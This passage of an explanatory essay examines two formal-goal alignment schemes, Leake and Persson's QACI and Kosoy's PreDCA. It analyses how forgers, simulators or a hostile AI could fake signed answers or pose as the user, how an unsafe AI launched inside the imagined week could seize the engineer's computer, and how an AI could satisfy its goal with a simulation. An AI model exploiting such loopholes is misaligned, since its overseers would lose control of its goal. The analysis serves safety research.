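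A match in an empty universe may do no harm, because nobody there has an opinion about the dam. But the same key produces a match in a universe whose inhabitants want to influence the goal. The imitators in the last section had to work out which file we hold and reproduce it. This loophole lets them skip both steps, because a blank patch of their world counts as a match.

Using a file that is not random does not solve the problem. If our universe produces the file from short laws and comparatively few random outcomes, then *f* can compute the key from the same laws and outcomes instead of storing it. This may take an enormous number of steps, but Loc only divides by that number, so even the 2⁸¹⁷ steps estimated earlier for computing the observable universe add a penalty of only 817 bits. Loc needs a much steeper penalty on time, or some other way of distinguishing a file from a key.

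### Every other random event

The estimate above treated only the tosses that made the file as random. An exact world-state also depends on every other random event up to that moment. The potassium in one human body undergoes about 4,000 radioactive decays a second, so in less than a month one body produces more random events than the file has bits.

Each independent random bit at least halves the weight of the honest pair. The false pair avoids this by using an early state, from before most of the random events. Leake and Persson chose a quantum machine hoping that our world-state's weight would not be exponentially small. This keeps the time needed to reach our world from growing exponentially, but they also multiply by the squared amplitude of one exact state, which shrinks exponentially with the number of random events.

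The natural fix is to group states. Two branches that differ only in when a potassium atom decayed contain the same office and the same file, so the formula could add their weights. Loc does this only when the states tie exactly for the highest weight. Otherwise it keeps the state with the highest weight and discards the rest, however many there are.

Grouping requires a rule for which states belong together, and physicists have not yet settled on one. Leake and Persson expect world-states to correspond to branches of a many-worlds universe, but in their sketch a world-state is a single arrangement of the tape, and what a physicist calls a branch may be spread over a vast number of arrangements. The commentary *Wavefunction branches demand a definition!* (Riedel, 2025) discusses a proposal for drawing these boundaries. A formal goal would need a rule that applies to every program, including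 programs with nothing like our physics.

Grouping would not help with the tosses that made the file, because the goal has to distinguish branches with different files. Finding a random file in a quantum universe therefore unavoidably requires those eight billion bits.

Quantum coin tosses also don't protect the file against forgery. Suppose someone in a distant galaxy tosses eight billion quantum coins and records the results. In one branch out of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, the record is identical to the designers' file, which is the same fraction of branches in which the designers' own tosses produced that file. The forger only needs to treat every possible result as if it were the right one, without knowing anything about the file or simulating our world.

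Leake lists as an open problem whether a hostile superintelligence could use many-worlds to forge any file the designers might produce. The calculation suggests that it could forge a file made entirely of coin tosses, using the same number of random bits as the designers. Any other difference between them would depend on whose laws and address are simpler, and a forger can choose a place that is easy to describe.

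Even a warm rock can produce a match, since its thermal noise encodes the file in some branch. *QACI the problem of blob location* calls accidental matches like this naive mislocations, and those that somebody arranged adversarial ones. Leake hopes that the correct matches will outweigh the naive ones, whose effects should be mostly noise. But there are a great many warm rocks, and each incurs the same penalty for its random bits as the office does. Unless something else distinguishes the office, it is hard to see why the correct match should have most of the weight.

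Structured data should be better at ruling out false matches in rocks and coins. A large encyclopedia contains millions of facts that fit together because they describe one planet, whereas noise would have to match even the most compressed version of the text by luck. However, a structured file is harder to replace. Few branches with our history contain an arbitrary string where the encyclopedia should be, so almost no past leads to the replacements. A file that identifies the world should therefore have as much structure as possible, and one that people will replace should be random. Leake and Persson use different files for the two jobs, although Loc has to find them all.

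## From the file to the answer a person would have given

A formula that can find a file and replace it can also describe an exchange that never took place. It replaces a file on someone's computer with a readable question, and the goal depends on what that person would have written in reply. Leake named QACI after the time between the question and the reply, the "question-answer counterfactual interval".

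### One question from start to finish

Suppose the designers choose the engineer at the dam. On Monday morning a program fills a one-gigabyte file on the engineer's computer with random bits, and the engineer opens it straight away. In the real world the file contains only noise, so the engineer has no question to answer. The designers launch the AI later.

The formula replaces the noise with a short text, such as Leake and Persson's "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros to the original length. In the resulting world-state, the engineer opens the file, finds a request, and works on it in an ordinary office with colleagues and books. Leake suggests allowing about a week. The engineer then saves the answer in another file, and the formula searches for that file in the futures of the changed world-state.

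Nobody has to know the answer beforehand. The formula goes through every string of the right length and weights it by how readily Loc, the location function from the last section, finds it. In simplified notation, with *q′* for the substituted question and π for a possible answer:

A(π) = Loc(π with its signature), searched in the futures of the world-state that contains *q′*

The formula then interprets the answer as mathematics. The answer should define a function that gives every possible action a score between 0 and 1, and the formula ignores any string that doesn't.

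The AI has little opportunity to manipulate the engineer, because the week comes before its launch. One character in the dialogue worries that the AI would ask whatever question leads to a convenient answer. Leake avoids this by fixing the first question in advance and letting the engineer's own replies determine the rest.

Christiano's deliberators had to find Earth among all the worlds they could simulate. The engineer has an easier task because the formula passes several inputs to the answer, including the universe's starting state and the location of the question file. The answer can use these inputs to put the original noise back in the file, which lets it refer to the actual world and score an action by what would happen there.

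An engineer who finds a readable file also learns that they exist only inside a formula, since the real file is noise. Christiano expected such a discovery to change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter. Leake thinks fictional people should care mainly about the world where someone is imagining them, because it is more real than theirs. She thinks some people understand this well enough to continue with the task, and claims that she could do it herself, but this is a judgement about character that the formula doesn't test.

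### Answers that ask further questions

Nobody could work out in a week what a very capable AI should do, so the engineer can answer with an expression that contains another question, such as "the scoring function I would return if the file contained these notes". The formula evaluates this expression by replacing the file's contents on Monday morning with the notes and calculating what the engineer would then return. The engineer who reads the notes has no memory of the previous attempt.

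An eight-billion-bit file leaves about 730 megabytes for notes after the signature, so the engineer can pass a lot of information from one attempt to the next. A chain of a million questions would give about 19,000 years of work, with every attempt taking place in the same week. A question can also include facts that no computer could work out in general, such as whether a given program will ever stop. This gives the engineer much the same powers as Christiano's ideal computer, though only between one attempt and the next.

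Long chains are fragile. If each week has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing no usable answer, perhaps because the engineer has an accident, a chain of 10,000 weeks has a 37% chance of finishing. Leake proposes that the engineer set up large networks of questions instead, so that later attempts can ignore a missing answer. With three independent attempts at each step, all three would fail about once in a trillion steps.

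However, the attempts are not fully independent, because they all start from the same Monday morning. If the truck's brakes have already failed by then, every version of the engineer may be in danger. The designers can partly check for this by waiting until the real week is over before they launch the AI. Copies of one person also share blind spots, and Leake's characters mention the risk that strange ideas spread through the notes. More copies would not reliably correct a mistake that they all find convincing.

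Errors in finding the files can accumulate too. If every new question required a new search for the original question file, and each search had a 99% chance of succeeding, the probability that a thousand searches would all succeed would be about 0.00004. Leake therefore has the formula find the question file once and pass its location to every later question. Each answer still needs its own search. The formula returns a weighted list of answers for each question, so the engineer's expression can discard answers that make no sense and use the next one.

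### What a signature proves

If the formula accepted any string as an answer, it would give more weight to strings that are easy to find everywhere. A short, common file that happened to define a scoring function could then outweigh anything the engineer wrote. Leake and Persson therefore require each answer to begin with a signature, a 2³¹-bit hash of the question and answer together, which is extremely unlikely to occur by accident. One commenter called the signing very unorthodox and saw no purpose in it, which is understandable because the post on the mathematics barely explains it.

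Leake and Persson list the properties the hash needs, but do not supply a function that has them. Different answers should almost never have the same hash. The designers must be able to compute it, but the AI must be unable to, however clever it is. Computing it must also take more time than a correct locating program can use. Leake and Persson suggest using a hash that requires a quantum computer and confining the AI to ordinary computers.

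The limit on running time is meant to stop a program from computing the signature itself instead of reading it from the world. Such a program could use the result as a key, as in the last section, and treat a blank space as the signed answer. Loc only divides by the running time, so a hash that takes 10³⁰ steps adds a penalty of just 100 bits. An ordinary computer can imitate a quantum computer with *n* qubits in roughly 2ⁿ steps, so a hash that needs 1,000 qubits would add about 1,000 bits.

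That might be enough if a short program could find the honest answer. The program that finds it shares most of its instructions with the one that finds the question, but it must also specify one exact world-state after a week of random events. Unless the formula groups states, as the last section suggested, those events add billions of bits, and a program that makes up a short answer and signs it will easily outweigh the one that finds the engineer's answer.

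The signature also doesn't show who wrote the answer. An ordinary digital signature depends on a secret key, but this hash uses only the question and the answer, so anyone with the right computer can sign any answer. The dialogue suggests including information that is highly entangled with our world, which might hinder a distant forger but not a later AI on the engineer's own planet.

### Rescaling the answers but not the questions

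Suppose Loc finds the question file in two places. In the *Office*, the engineer spends the whole week on the answer and saves it on another computer, where it is hard to find. In the *Hut*, somebody types a careless reply within the hour and saves it next to the question.

| Place | Weight of question | Total weight of answers | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Office* | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.00006 | 0.6 |
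| *Hut* | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.2 |

If the formula multiplied the two weights, the *Office* would have about 3% of the influence, even though the question is more likely to be there. Leake and Persson therefore rescale the answers in each place so that their weights add up to one, which gives the *Office* 75%. They want the engineer to be able to do complicated things without losing influence, and they hope that finding the question is enough to identify the right world.

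The formula must not rescale the question weights within each universe, because they contain the evidence about which world is ours. Rescaling would give a universe where the file is almost impossible to find as much influence as an equally simple one where it is easy to find.

Rescaling causes trouble when nobody answers. Suppose the engineer in the *Office* falls ill and writes nothing, and the only matches are accidental, with a total weight of 10⁻⁴⁰. Rescaling raises that total to one, so these accidental answers get the entire 0.6. The formula makes an exception only if there are no matches at all, which will hardly ever happen because the simplicity weight gives every program a weight above zero. A minimum weight, below which a question counts as unanswered, would fix this, but the designers would have to choose it without knowing how hard the real answer is to find.

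### Two files that identify the world

So far, only a random file connects the formula to our world, and a record of coin tosses in a distant galaxy matches such a file just as well. One of Leake's characters says there ought to be better ways to select hypotheses that look like our world. The remedy adds two large observation files, μ₁ and μ₂ (mu), which the formula also has to find. Leake's main example of their contents is a dump of Wikipedia. Leake and Persson would add other large parts of the internet, a copy of a language model, the AI's own code and a full explanation of the plan.

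The designers produce μ₁ before the question file. They produce μ₂, which is mostly μ₁ with newer material, after the question file but before they launch the AI. In simplified notation, the complete score is:

Score(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × K(ξ) × Loc(μ₁) × Loc(μ₂) × Loc(*q*) × [Σ N(*u*) × *u*(*a*)]

Here *s* is a universe's starting state and ξ (xi) is the instructions that the searches share. In the brackets, *u* is a scoring function that somebody returned and N(*u*) is its rescaled weight. The formula has the general form from the dam example. The first two factors are the prior, the three values of Loc measure correspondence, and the brackets contain the verdict on the action.

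The observation files are a good defence against accidental matches. If μ₁ still has 100 billion bits after the best possible compression, a program that doesn't find it in the world has to store all of them. The second file adds less protection than its size suggests, because a program that already contains μ₁ needs only the newer material.

This defence depends on counting every stored bit, so Leake rejected letting the programs use the observations without counting the bits needed to store them. If they could, storing μ₁ would take perhaps a few dozen bits instead of 100 billion, and almost any universe would match.

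The question must also come between the two observations. To ensure this, the formula searches for both μ₂ and the question in the futures of the world-state that contains μ₁, and requires the question's world-state to lead to μ₂'s with more weight than μ₂'s leads to the question's. Leake calls this a bit hacky.

As written, the condition checks only the order in time. If the question's state occurs only at step 100 and μ₂'s state only at step 200, the condition holds even if the two states are in different quantum branches and neither leads to the other. The formula for futures in the last section has the same fault, and the same repair would work here.

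Leake also considers replacing the fixed observation files with something like a catalogue of the whole internet. The AI could look up any page. Each page would stay the same once fetched, so the catalogue would behave like a constant in the mathematics. A forger would then have to imitate everything the AI might look up. But the AI would need internet access before anyone knew whether its goal was right, and Leake thinks the security problems probably rule this out.

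### Does the noise average out?

Even with the observations, Loc will sometimes find a question or an answer in the wrong place by accident. The correct matches will outweigh the accidental ones, as Leake hopes, only under certain conditions.

Suppose the correct matches have 1% of the weight and give good actions 0.9 and bad ones 0.1. The other 99% is split equally among a million accidental scoring functions, which give every action independent random scores between 0 and 1. The random scores average about 0.5 for both a typical good action and a typical bad one, while the correct matches add 0.008 more to the good action's weighted score.

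The AI chooses among all 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible commands of 1,000 characters, not just two typical actions, and the luckiest command gets about 0.03 more than average from the noise. Some good commands will be lucky too, but only if there are enough of them. In this example, the AI picks a bad command if a good one requires specific values for more than about 3,700 of the 8,000 bits, or about 460 characters. A command that builds and launches a better AI might well be that specific. With a billion accidental functions instead of a million, the luckiest command gains only about 0.001, so the correct matches determine which command the AI picks.

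Averaging therefore works if the accidental functions are numerous, similar in weight and unrelated to one another. The simplicity weight makes this unlikely, because programs that make up an answer get far more weight if the answer is short. A handful of very simple functions could then have most of the accidental weight. If one of them has 5% of the total and scores commands by their proportion of ones, it can make two commands' scores differ by up to 0.05, which outweighs the 0.008. The AI would then choose a command mostly for its proportion of ones rather than its effects.

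### Forged answers

Leake worries more about deliberate forgeries. The engineer's world continues after the imagined week, and somebody may eventually launch an AI there. That AI could fill the space around it with signed answers that serve its own goals. It would find instructions in μ₁, which contains an explanation of the plan.

The proposed defence is Loc's rule of choosing the nearest match in time. It is weak because the weight falls only with the square of the elapsed time. An answer forged ten years after the question has a disadvantage of 18 bits against one written after a week, and an answer forged after a thousand years has a disadvantage of 31 bits. The forger could make up for the 31 bits by writing somewhere that takes 31 fewer bits to describe, since the rule doesn't compare matches found by different pairs of programs.

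A steeper decline over time would help against later AIs, because a correct answer has to appear within a week anyway. The formula could even exclude everything after that. But a time limit does not help against forgers in another universe who copy the observations and the question, as in the argument about malign hypotheses, because their answer can appear within the hour.

For that case, Leake hopes that the people answering the questions will develop a decision theory that makes forgeries harmless. But those people influence the goal only through the correct matches. If forgers have nearly all the weight, good reasoning can at best help the engineer bargain with them.

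Leake and Persson also consider changing how the formula combines the scoring functions. Simple averaging rewards exaggeration. Suppose the dam's residents have a weight of 0.7 and score keeping the gate shut at 0.6 and opening it at 0.5, while a forger with a weight of 0.1 scores keeping it shut at 0 and opening it at 1. The weighted totals are then 0.42 for keeping it shut and 0.45 for opening it, so the forger's choice wins even though the forger has only a seventh of the residents' weight.

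Leake and Persson tentatively suggest Rose bargaining, a method by the researcher Diffractor that should make it harder for scoring functions to threaten one another. Leake's other ideas include giving less weight to extreme scores and giving each function a fixed number of votes. These might prevent a small group of forgers from having more influence than their weight justifies. But a rule based only on scoring functions and their weights provides no way to distinguish residents from forgers, so it cannot help if the forgers have most of the weight.

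The authors considered two further changes but couldn't see how either would solve the problem. One was to have the formula also locate the AI's code or its chosen action, to connect the files more closely with the AI. The other was to have the engineer rate whole worlds rather than actions, so that the AI might disregard forged worlds in which it could change little. In her list of open problems, Leake asks whether the locating programs could be required to be agents trying to find the file in the intended way. That would bring back the difficulty of defining an agent, which she had hoped to avoid by searching for bitstrings.

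### An unsafe AI inside the week

Choosing the nearest match in time does not protect against an unsafe AI that somebody launches during the imagined week. The AI could take over the engineer's computer and write the answer itself. Leake lists this as an open problem and offers no defence.

If nobody launched such an AI during the real week, a launch is also unlikely in any one imagined week that starts out almost the same. But the engineer may use a very large number of weeks. With a chance of one in a million per week, ten million weeks would contain about ten launches. The notes could also raise the risk, since they may include solutions to problems that no computer in the engineer's world could solve, and somebody could use those solutions to build an AI.

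Asking several copies of the engineer helps much less here than it does with trucks, because a missing answer is easy to notice. An AI could instead write notes that persuade the next engineer or contain a program that takes over the next computer. Shorter intervals would reduce the danger but leave less time for thought. The designers can't choose a safer week from the past, because somebody has to be ready to read the file and answer it.

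### Criticism and later history

Some critics objected that the scheme has too many parts, each resting on an assumption that an intelligent adversary could exploit. A commenter on Leake's dialogue thought the AI would probably have to be far more intelligent than humans before it could do anything useful. The commenter preferred a system that works at low levels of ability, so that people can increase its power gradually and stop as soon as it has enough to save the world.

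A reader of *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* was also unsure whether QACI allows easy tasks before hard ones. The reply was that QACI had recently changed from scoring worlds to scoring actions, so a weaker AI could output something modest, such as written advice for humans. This is an improvement, because people can examine advice before they follow it. But a weak AI would still have to guess which actions score well under an extremely complicated formula, and nobody could easily check the guess.

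The plan received less scrutiny than it needed. Leake said she had no mathematical education and was writing the mathematics because hardly anyone else would. She knew of at least one other person who understood it somewhat well, and she asked readers to look for mistakes. A commenter on Orthogonal's founding announcement was sad that so few people engaged with its research.

Leake's announcement, *Orthogonal*, described a non-profit based in Europe with QACI as its foremost agenda. She expected significant progress within "months to years". By April 2024 she had doubts about many-worlds that also affect QACI. She argued that if people in a quantum universe have exponentially little weight, there is about as much reason to locate them in a Game of Life that generates every possible brain state by brute force. That Game of Life could also generate every question file and every signed answer.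 She mentioned pilot-wave theory, which has a single history, as one possible solution. QACI's formula relies on a quantum machine that carries all the branches, so if she is right, it needs a different model of physics.

In March 2026 Leake's Alignment Forum profile still listed her as Orthogonal's co-founder and head of research. Her appeal for donations was also still online, with the founding announcement's description of several promising researchers who intended to work full-time. This suggests that the organisation still existed, but gives little indication of whether anyone was still working on QACI.

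## Kosoy's search for the agents who built the AI

An AI exists because certain people built it and nobody stopped them. Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance) uses this fact to find them. A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI from ever running. In each hypothesis about the world, the AI looks for its precursors, decides which of them is its user, infers what that person wants and pursues it. None of these steps requires a stored file, a brain scan or answers to questions.

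Kosoy outlined the PreDCA protocol in 2022. It rests on a theory from *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in late 2021. (Appel writes as Diffractor and devised Rose bargaining.) PreDCA uses the theory to tell which programs a described world runs, whether a program is an agent, and what that agent is trying to achieve.

### A world together with its computations

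Most theoretical models of AI describe the world only through the AI's inputs. Such an AI takes its own existence for granted, so it cannot consider who built it. It can also treat strange hypotheses as simple. For example, a towel thrown over its camera turns every pixel black, which is easy to describe in terms of inputs. A hypothesis in which the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black is therefore only slightly longer than ordinary physics, although an outside observer would find it absurd for physics to depend on a towel.

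Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses describe the world from outside. Each covers both the physical states the universe could be in and the outputs of programs, including outputs nobody has worked out. The physical states can be described in whatever terms suit the hypothesis, such as atoms or quantum fields. Each hypothesis also links the physical states to the program outputs. For example, if a computer is about to display the result of a long calculation, the hypothesis may leave the result open and still require the number on the screen to match it.

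"Infra-Bayesian" refers to how the theory handles ignorance. An ordinary Bayesian has to give every open question a probability, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can contain a set of probability distributions, and the AI judges each course of action by the worst distribution in the set. Economists call this kind of ignorance Knightian uncertainty. These sets are also used to define counterfactuals. To ask what would follow if a program's output were 0, one keeps only the distributions in which the output is always 0.

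### Which programs a world runs

The theory's bridge transform turns a hypothesis into a statement about which programs are running. Kosoy told Filan that a universe runs a program if the universe would look different had the program's output been different. Chalmers gives a similar answer to the claim that a rock implements a traffic light, since both accounts depend on what would have happened otherwise.

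Take one program, which controls the dam's gate and outputs either "open" or "shut", and two physical states, a gate that ends up open and a gate that ends up shut. The motor sometimes sticks and the keeper sometimes opens the gate by hand, so the gate doesn't always follow the program. The hypothesis leaves the output open and gives these probabilities:

| Output of the program | Gate ends up open | Gate ends up shut |
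|---|---|---|
| "Open" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "Shut" | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.4. In that share of cases, the gate could have ended up in the same position whichever output the program had, so its position doesn't show that the program ran. It does show this in the other 0.6, so the world runs the program with a probability of at least 0.6.

The formal definition gives the same limit. Suppose the output is "open", and consider the cases in which the physical state doesn't settle the output. The definition requires that the hypothesis still allow the result if we change the output to "shut" in all those cases. When the output is "shut", the hypothesis allows an open gate at most 0.3 of the time. The hypothesis must also allow the original cases, where the output is "open" and the gate is shut at most 0.1 of the time. The unsettled cases therefore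 have a total probability of at most 0.4. If the gate always followed the program, the limit would be zero and the program would certainly run. The limit would be one if the gate ignored the program.

The calculation has to treat each hypothesis separately. Suppose the gate always does what the program outputs under one hypothesis, and always does the opposite under another because the wires are crossed. The program certainly runs under both. But if we average the two hypotheses first, the gate has an even chance of being open whatever the program outputs, and the evidence that the program runs disappears. Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the bridge transform to every hypothesis in the prior and then combine the results.

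An AI can use this test to find itself. Its code is a program that takes a history of observations and returns an action. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the AI compares a counterfactual in which its code responds to a red room by raising the left arm with one in which it raises the right. If the hypothesized world differs between the two, that world runs the AI's code on an observation of a red room. The hypothesis doesn't have to specify where the AI is or how to read its camera.

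In this theory, it matters only whether a universe runs a program on a given input, not how many copies of the program it runs. With extractors, by contrast, a thousand copies of the designers' file could give a universe a thousand times the weight. Kosoy defended ignoring the number of copies to Filan by imagining two servers running the same AI in separate rooms, then side by side, then merged into one machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors. There is no obvious point at which the two copies become one, so she doubts that the number of copies means anything.

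### The monotonicity problem

The gate example has a lower limit of 0.6 but no upper limit below one, because a chip that the hypothesis doesn't mention might also run the program. A more detailed description can always reveal more programs, so no hypothesis can rule a program out.

This restricts what an AI can want. Suppose it can leave the gate connected to the program or disconnect it completely. If it wants the program to run, it compares the worst cases, which are a 0.6 probability of running with the connection and zero without it, and leaves the gate connected. If it wants the program not to run, the worst case for either action is that the program runs anyway, so the preference doesn't affect its choice. Kosoy and Appel conclude that running more programs must never make an outcome worse by the standard of the AI's goal. They call this the monotonicity principle.

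The principle allows a goal to favour one output of a program over another, but not to prefer that the program not run at all. An AI that follows it can't hold that it would be better for a miserable person never to have existed. For an AI that cares only about its own experience, being switched off is the worst possible outcome. Every additional copy of itself is welcome, because the best-off copy determines how well the AI is doing.

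A more serious problem is that an AI could satisfy a formal goal with a simulation. Suppose a computer simulates the valley with everyone dry, and a world containing only that simulation would count as good. If the real valley floods, the world also runs the programs of residents with water in their houses, but under the theory, additional programs can't make a world worse. The theory also doesn't distinguish between a valley and a simulation of one, because it values computations regardless of what they run on. An AI that had made such a simulation would therefore have no reason to keep the real gate shut.

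Kosoy and Appel offer four responses, roughly in order of plausibility. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, in which case their preferences need a different theory. Something may be wrong with the mathematics. An agent may always give some probability to surviving its own death, so that death is no longer the worst outcome. Or the principle may be right, and people should accept it. The first response seems the most natural, but it is awkward for PreDCA, which would have to infer what humans want in a language that can't express some of it. In a later review of the theory, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection and said that every solution she knew required accepting something strange.

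In April 2025, Marcus Ogren published a non-monotonic version, which allows goals that are better met when a program doesn't run. This removes the conflict with people who want to prevent miserable lives. To avoid the conclusion of the argument above, any such version must either let hypotheses rule programs out or have the AI stop assuming the worst about programs it can't rule out. Kosoy and Appel had considered a simple way to let hypotheses rule programs out, by keeping only the cases in which as few programs run as the hypothesis permits. They objected that a more detailed hypothesis might then contradict the coarser version instead of refining it, and they expected this to make learning harder.

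### Who could have stopped the AI

The first step of PreDCA proper is to find the precursors. Let G be the AI's program and H another agent in the described world. A policy is a rule for what H does in every situation. H is a precursor if there is some policy such that G's code would never have run had H followed it.

An agent H is a precursor if some policy H could have followed would have prevented the AI's launch, even if H had no reason to follow it or didn't know what it would do. The engineer who launched the AI is a precursor because the engineer could have gone home instead. The engineer's cat also counts because it could have chewed through a cable, as does a stranger in another country who could have typed the right password by luck. The list of precursors is therefore very long, and the later steps have to shorten it.

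Anyone whose existence depends on what the AI does can't be on the list. Otherwise, the AI might create an easily pleased agent and adopt it as the user. The rule also keeps the AI from gaining anything by changing people's values after it starts, since the relevant values are those of the people who existed beforehand. QACI protects the engineer's week in the same way, by placing it before the launch.

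Kosoy pointed out a technical flaw in her definition. The counterfactual "the engineer goes home" keeps only the distributions in which that happens. If a hypothesis makes it certain that the engineer launches the AI, there are no such distributions, and the definition fails to detect the engineer, who is the most obvious precursor.

Her repair is to also consider vaguer versions of the hypothesis, which she calls coarsenings. One of them might include the same laws of physics but leave open what the engineer does. The counterfactual then works, and the AI does not run. Since many coarsenings are possible, she proposes weighting them all by simplicity, applying the counterfactual to the whole collection and rescaling the result. This seems sensible, but whether it detects the right people depends on which coarsenings are simple. Kosoy listed possible holes in the definition of a precursor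 among her main concerns.

### What an agent wants

The AI also has to tell agents from other programs and infer their goals. PreDCA does both with one measure, which compares what a program does with what random policies would do. For a program H and a utility function U, in simplified notation:

g(H, U) = −log₂ (share of random policies that score at least as well on U as H does)

If half of all random policies do as well, g is one bit. If one in 1,024 does, g is ten bits.

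Suppose the engineer decides on each of 20 nights whether to open the gate. There are 2²⁰ possible policies, about a million. The engineer opens the gate on ten nights and makes one mistake, on the thirteenth night, when the valley gets wet. The table compares four utility functions that might explain this record. Each scores a policy by how many nights it does the right thing, except the third, which gives credit only for a perfect match. The description lengths are guesses.

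| Possible goal | Policies that do as well | *g* | Length of goal in bits | *g* minus length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the valley dry | 21 | 15.6 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Keep it dry except on night 13 | 1 | 20.0 | 17 | 3.0 |
| Do exactly what the engineer did | 1 | 20.0 | 23 | −3.0 |
| Open the gate every night | 616,666 | 0.8 | 4 | −3.2 |

Each additional bit in the last column doubles a goal's weight, so keeping the valley dry is about six times as likely as the version with an exception, and about 390 times as likely as the goal of doing exactly what the engineer did. Subtracting the length is essential because any object perfectly achieves the goal of being exactly what it is. For a kitchen table, that goal takes so long to describe that the table doesn't count as an agent, despite its extremely high score.

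The same figure helps determine which program the user is. Infinitely many programs would produce a given person's behaviour, and the AI selects the one with the highest value in the last column.

The engineer's single mistake is classified as a mistake, but a regular one might not be. Suppose the engineer is tired every Friday for 20 weeks and gets the gate wrong each time. Treating these as 20 mistakes in 140 nights lowers *g* by about 80 bits, while adding "except on Fridays" to the goal takes perhaps ten. The goal with the exception would therefore score about 70 bits better, which would lead us to infer that the engineer wants the valley to flood on Fridays. People's biases are often regular, so this is a serious fault in a method that learns values from behaviour alone. A richer record might help, such as one that includes the engineer's dismay the next morning.

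One reader raised a different objection. If the random policies are uniformly random, *g* can grow without limit as the person makes more decisions, while a complete description of their brain has a fixed length. Eventually, the goal that best explains anyone's behaviour is to act exactly like a copy of their brain. If the brain takes a million bits more to describe than the person's real goal, and the person errs in 5% of yes-or-no decisions, this happens after about 3.5 million decisions.

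Kosoy and Appel suggest drawing the random policies from a simplicity prior, which deals with this. A program for the brain is then one of the random policies, and its weight halves with each bit of its length. However many decisions the person makes, *g* can't exceed that length by much, so subtracting the length of the brain-copying goal leaves about zero. The random policies also have to exclude slow programs. Otherwise a short program that plans by brute force would do as well as any real agent, and nothing would score highly. Kosoy's definition has parameters for computing resources that could be used to exclude slow programs.

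Unlike the people in QACI or in Christiano's scheme, the user of PreDCA never finds out that they are hypothetical, because the AI studies what they actually did. The drawback is that nobody reflects before their values take effect. Also, once the AI is confident that it has correctly identified its user, it will defer to that person only as far as the inferred utility function requires. Kosoy also considers this a weakness, and hopes that better tools for inspecting the AI would reduce the danger.

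### Narrowing the list to the user

Kosoy's first outline combined the utility functions of all the AI's human precursors. These might include everyone who ever lived, and perhaps some of their evolutionary ancestors. She then proposed identifying the user by how closely they interact with the AI.

The test measures how much another agent's observations would reveal about the AI's actions if the AI did something random, such as printing 100 coin tosses. An engineer who reads all the tosses on a screen gets 100 bits of information about them, while a neighbour who sees only that the screen is on gets almost none. The same test in the other direction measures how much the AI's inputs reveal about what the other agent does.

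Together, the two form a loop from the AI to an agent and back, and the user is the precursor with the shortest loop. An engineer at the keyboard can respond within a second. Somebody on the Moon would need at least two and a half seconds, the time light takes to go there and back. For aliens ten light years away, the loop takes at least 20 years. If several agents are about equally quick, Kosoy would choose the one whose observations carry the most information about the AI's actions.

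The nearest precursor may be a program rather than a person. For example, a virus scanner on the AI's own computer can respond within a millisecond and could have stopped the AI from running. The AI therefore still needs some way to recognise humans, or at least to rule out simple programs.

### Discarding worlds with the wrong makers

A classifier sorts precursors into three groups. Humans count as benign, and animals, earlier AIs and similar agents that existed before the AI count as irrelevant. A precursor that definitely belongs to neither group is malign, and the AI discards the whole hypothesis that contains it. Kosoy suggested that the classifier use the measure of agency, the computing power each agent seems to have, information about other AIs and a very rough model of the human brain based on neuroscience. She had no concrete plan for building it and thought that doing so would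 need help from outside computer science.

The rule is aimed at the imitators behind malign hypotheses. Whoever runs a simulation can usually switch it off. If the AI exists only inside their simulation, they could have prevented it from running, which makes them precursors.

The rule therefore works as a correspondence measure. It sets a hypothesis's correspondence to zero if the wrong kind of agent stands behind the AI, however well the hypothesis fits the data. The makers of *Stage*, the forged world in the dam example, matched both records perfectly and tipped the decision towards opening the gate. But they could also have stopped the AI:

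| Hypothesis | Who could have stopped the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Valley* | Engineers, residents and their pets | Kept |
| *Stage* | The same, plus the makers of the simulation | Discarded |
| A program that runs every program in turn | Nobody | Kept, but contains no user |

Without *Stage*, the gate stays shut. The third world is extremely simple and certainly runs the AI's code, but it would run that code no matter what anyone else there did. The AI therefore has no precursors in that world, and the world does not affect the choice between actions.

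*Shore* would also pass, since its residents are human. The rule can't distinguish our world from another ordinary one. The AI uses its inputs for that, because a hypothesis has to describe a world where the AI's code runs on the inputs it has actually received.

The best idea in Kosoy's proposal is to test how the AI came to exist in a world, rather than whether that world resembles ours. This is much harder to fake, because the imitators' power to interfere with the AI is what identifies them.

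The rule could also discard the true hypothesis. If an alien civilisation ever arose close enough and early enough to have reached Earth before the AI started, some policy of theirs would have prevented the AI, and they are not human. Kosoy intended non-human agents in the real past to count as irrelevant, but the classifier would need some way to distinguish a real alien from a simulator. The rule would also fail to exclude simulators if they were our descendants running a simulation of our century, or imitators who had built themselves human-like minds.

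Kosoy asked that the classifier identify most malign hypotheses, measured by weight, but that may not be enough. If malign hypotheses hold 99.9999999% of the weight, the figure Christiano used in his exchange with her, and the classifier catches 99% of them, the remaining ones would still have ten million times the weight of the true hypothesis.

Physicalism should reduce the imitators' lead even before the classifier is applied. In the earlier estimate, most of that lead came from the bits needed to specify the address of our file and the instructions for reading a disk, and a physicalist hypothesis needs neither. But the imitators save bits too, because they no longer have to write their output somewhere easy to describe, and one universe with a short description can contain simulations of many AIs with no extra bits needed to single out ours. In Xu's rough figures, their universe and output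 location together took only 128 bits. If our own laws and starting state take more than that, the imitators may still be ahead.

### Can a simulator pass for the user?

In late 2022, the researcher Martín Soto wrote a critique of PreDCA, and Kosoy answered it in the comments. Soto's main worry was that the AI still has to search an enormous space of hypotheses and remove the dangerous ones by approximate methods, as in many other alignment proposals. A rough model of human thinking wouldn't stop imitators, because they could resemble humans as closely as the details of the search allowed.

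Kosoy replied that she no longer considered the model of the human brain or the special filters necessary. By then, her approach relied mainly on user detection. Any agent whose loop with the AI is shorter than some threshold counts as a user, and the AI discards a hypothesis with no users or with more than one.

Soto suggested that a simulator could get inside the threshold and push the real user out. It could vary tiny details of the simulation in response to what the AI does, and it could read the AI's outputs before the simulated user sees them, perhaps by running the simulation slowly.

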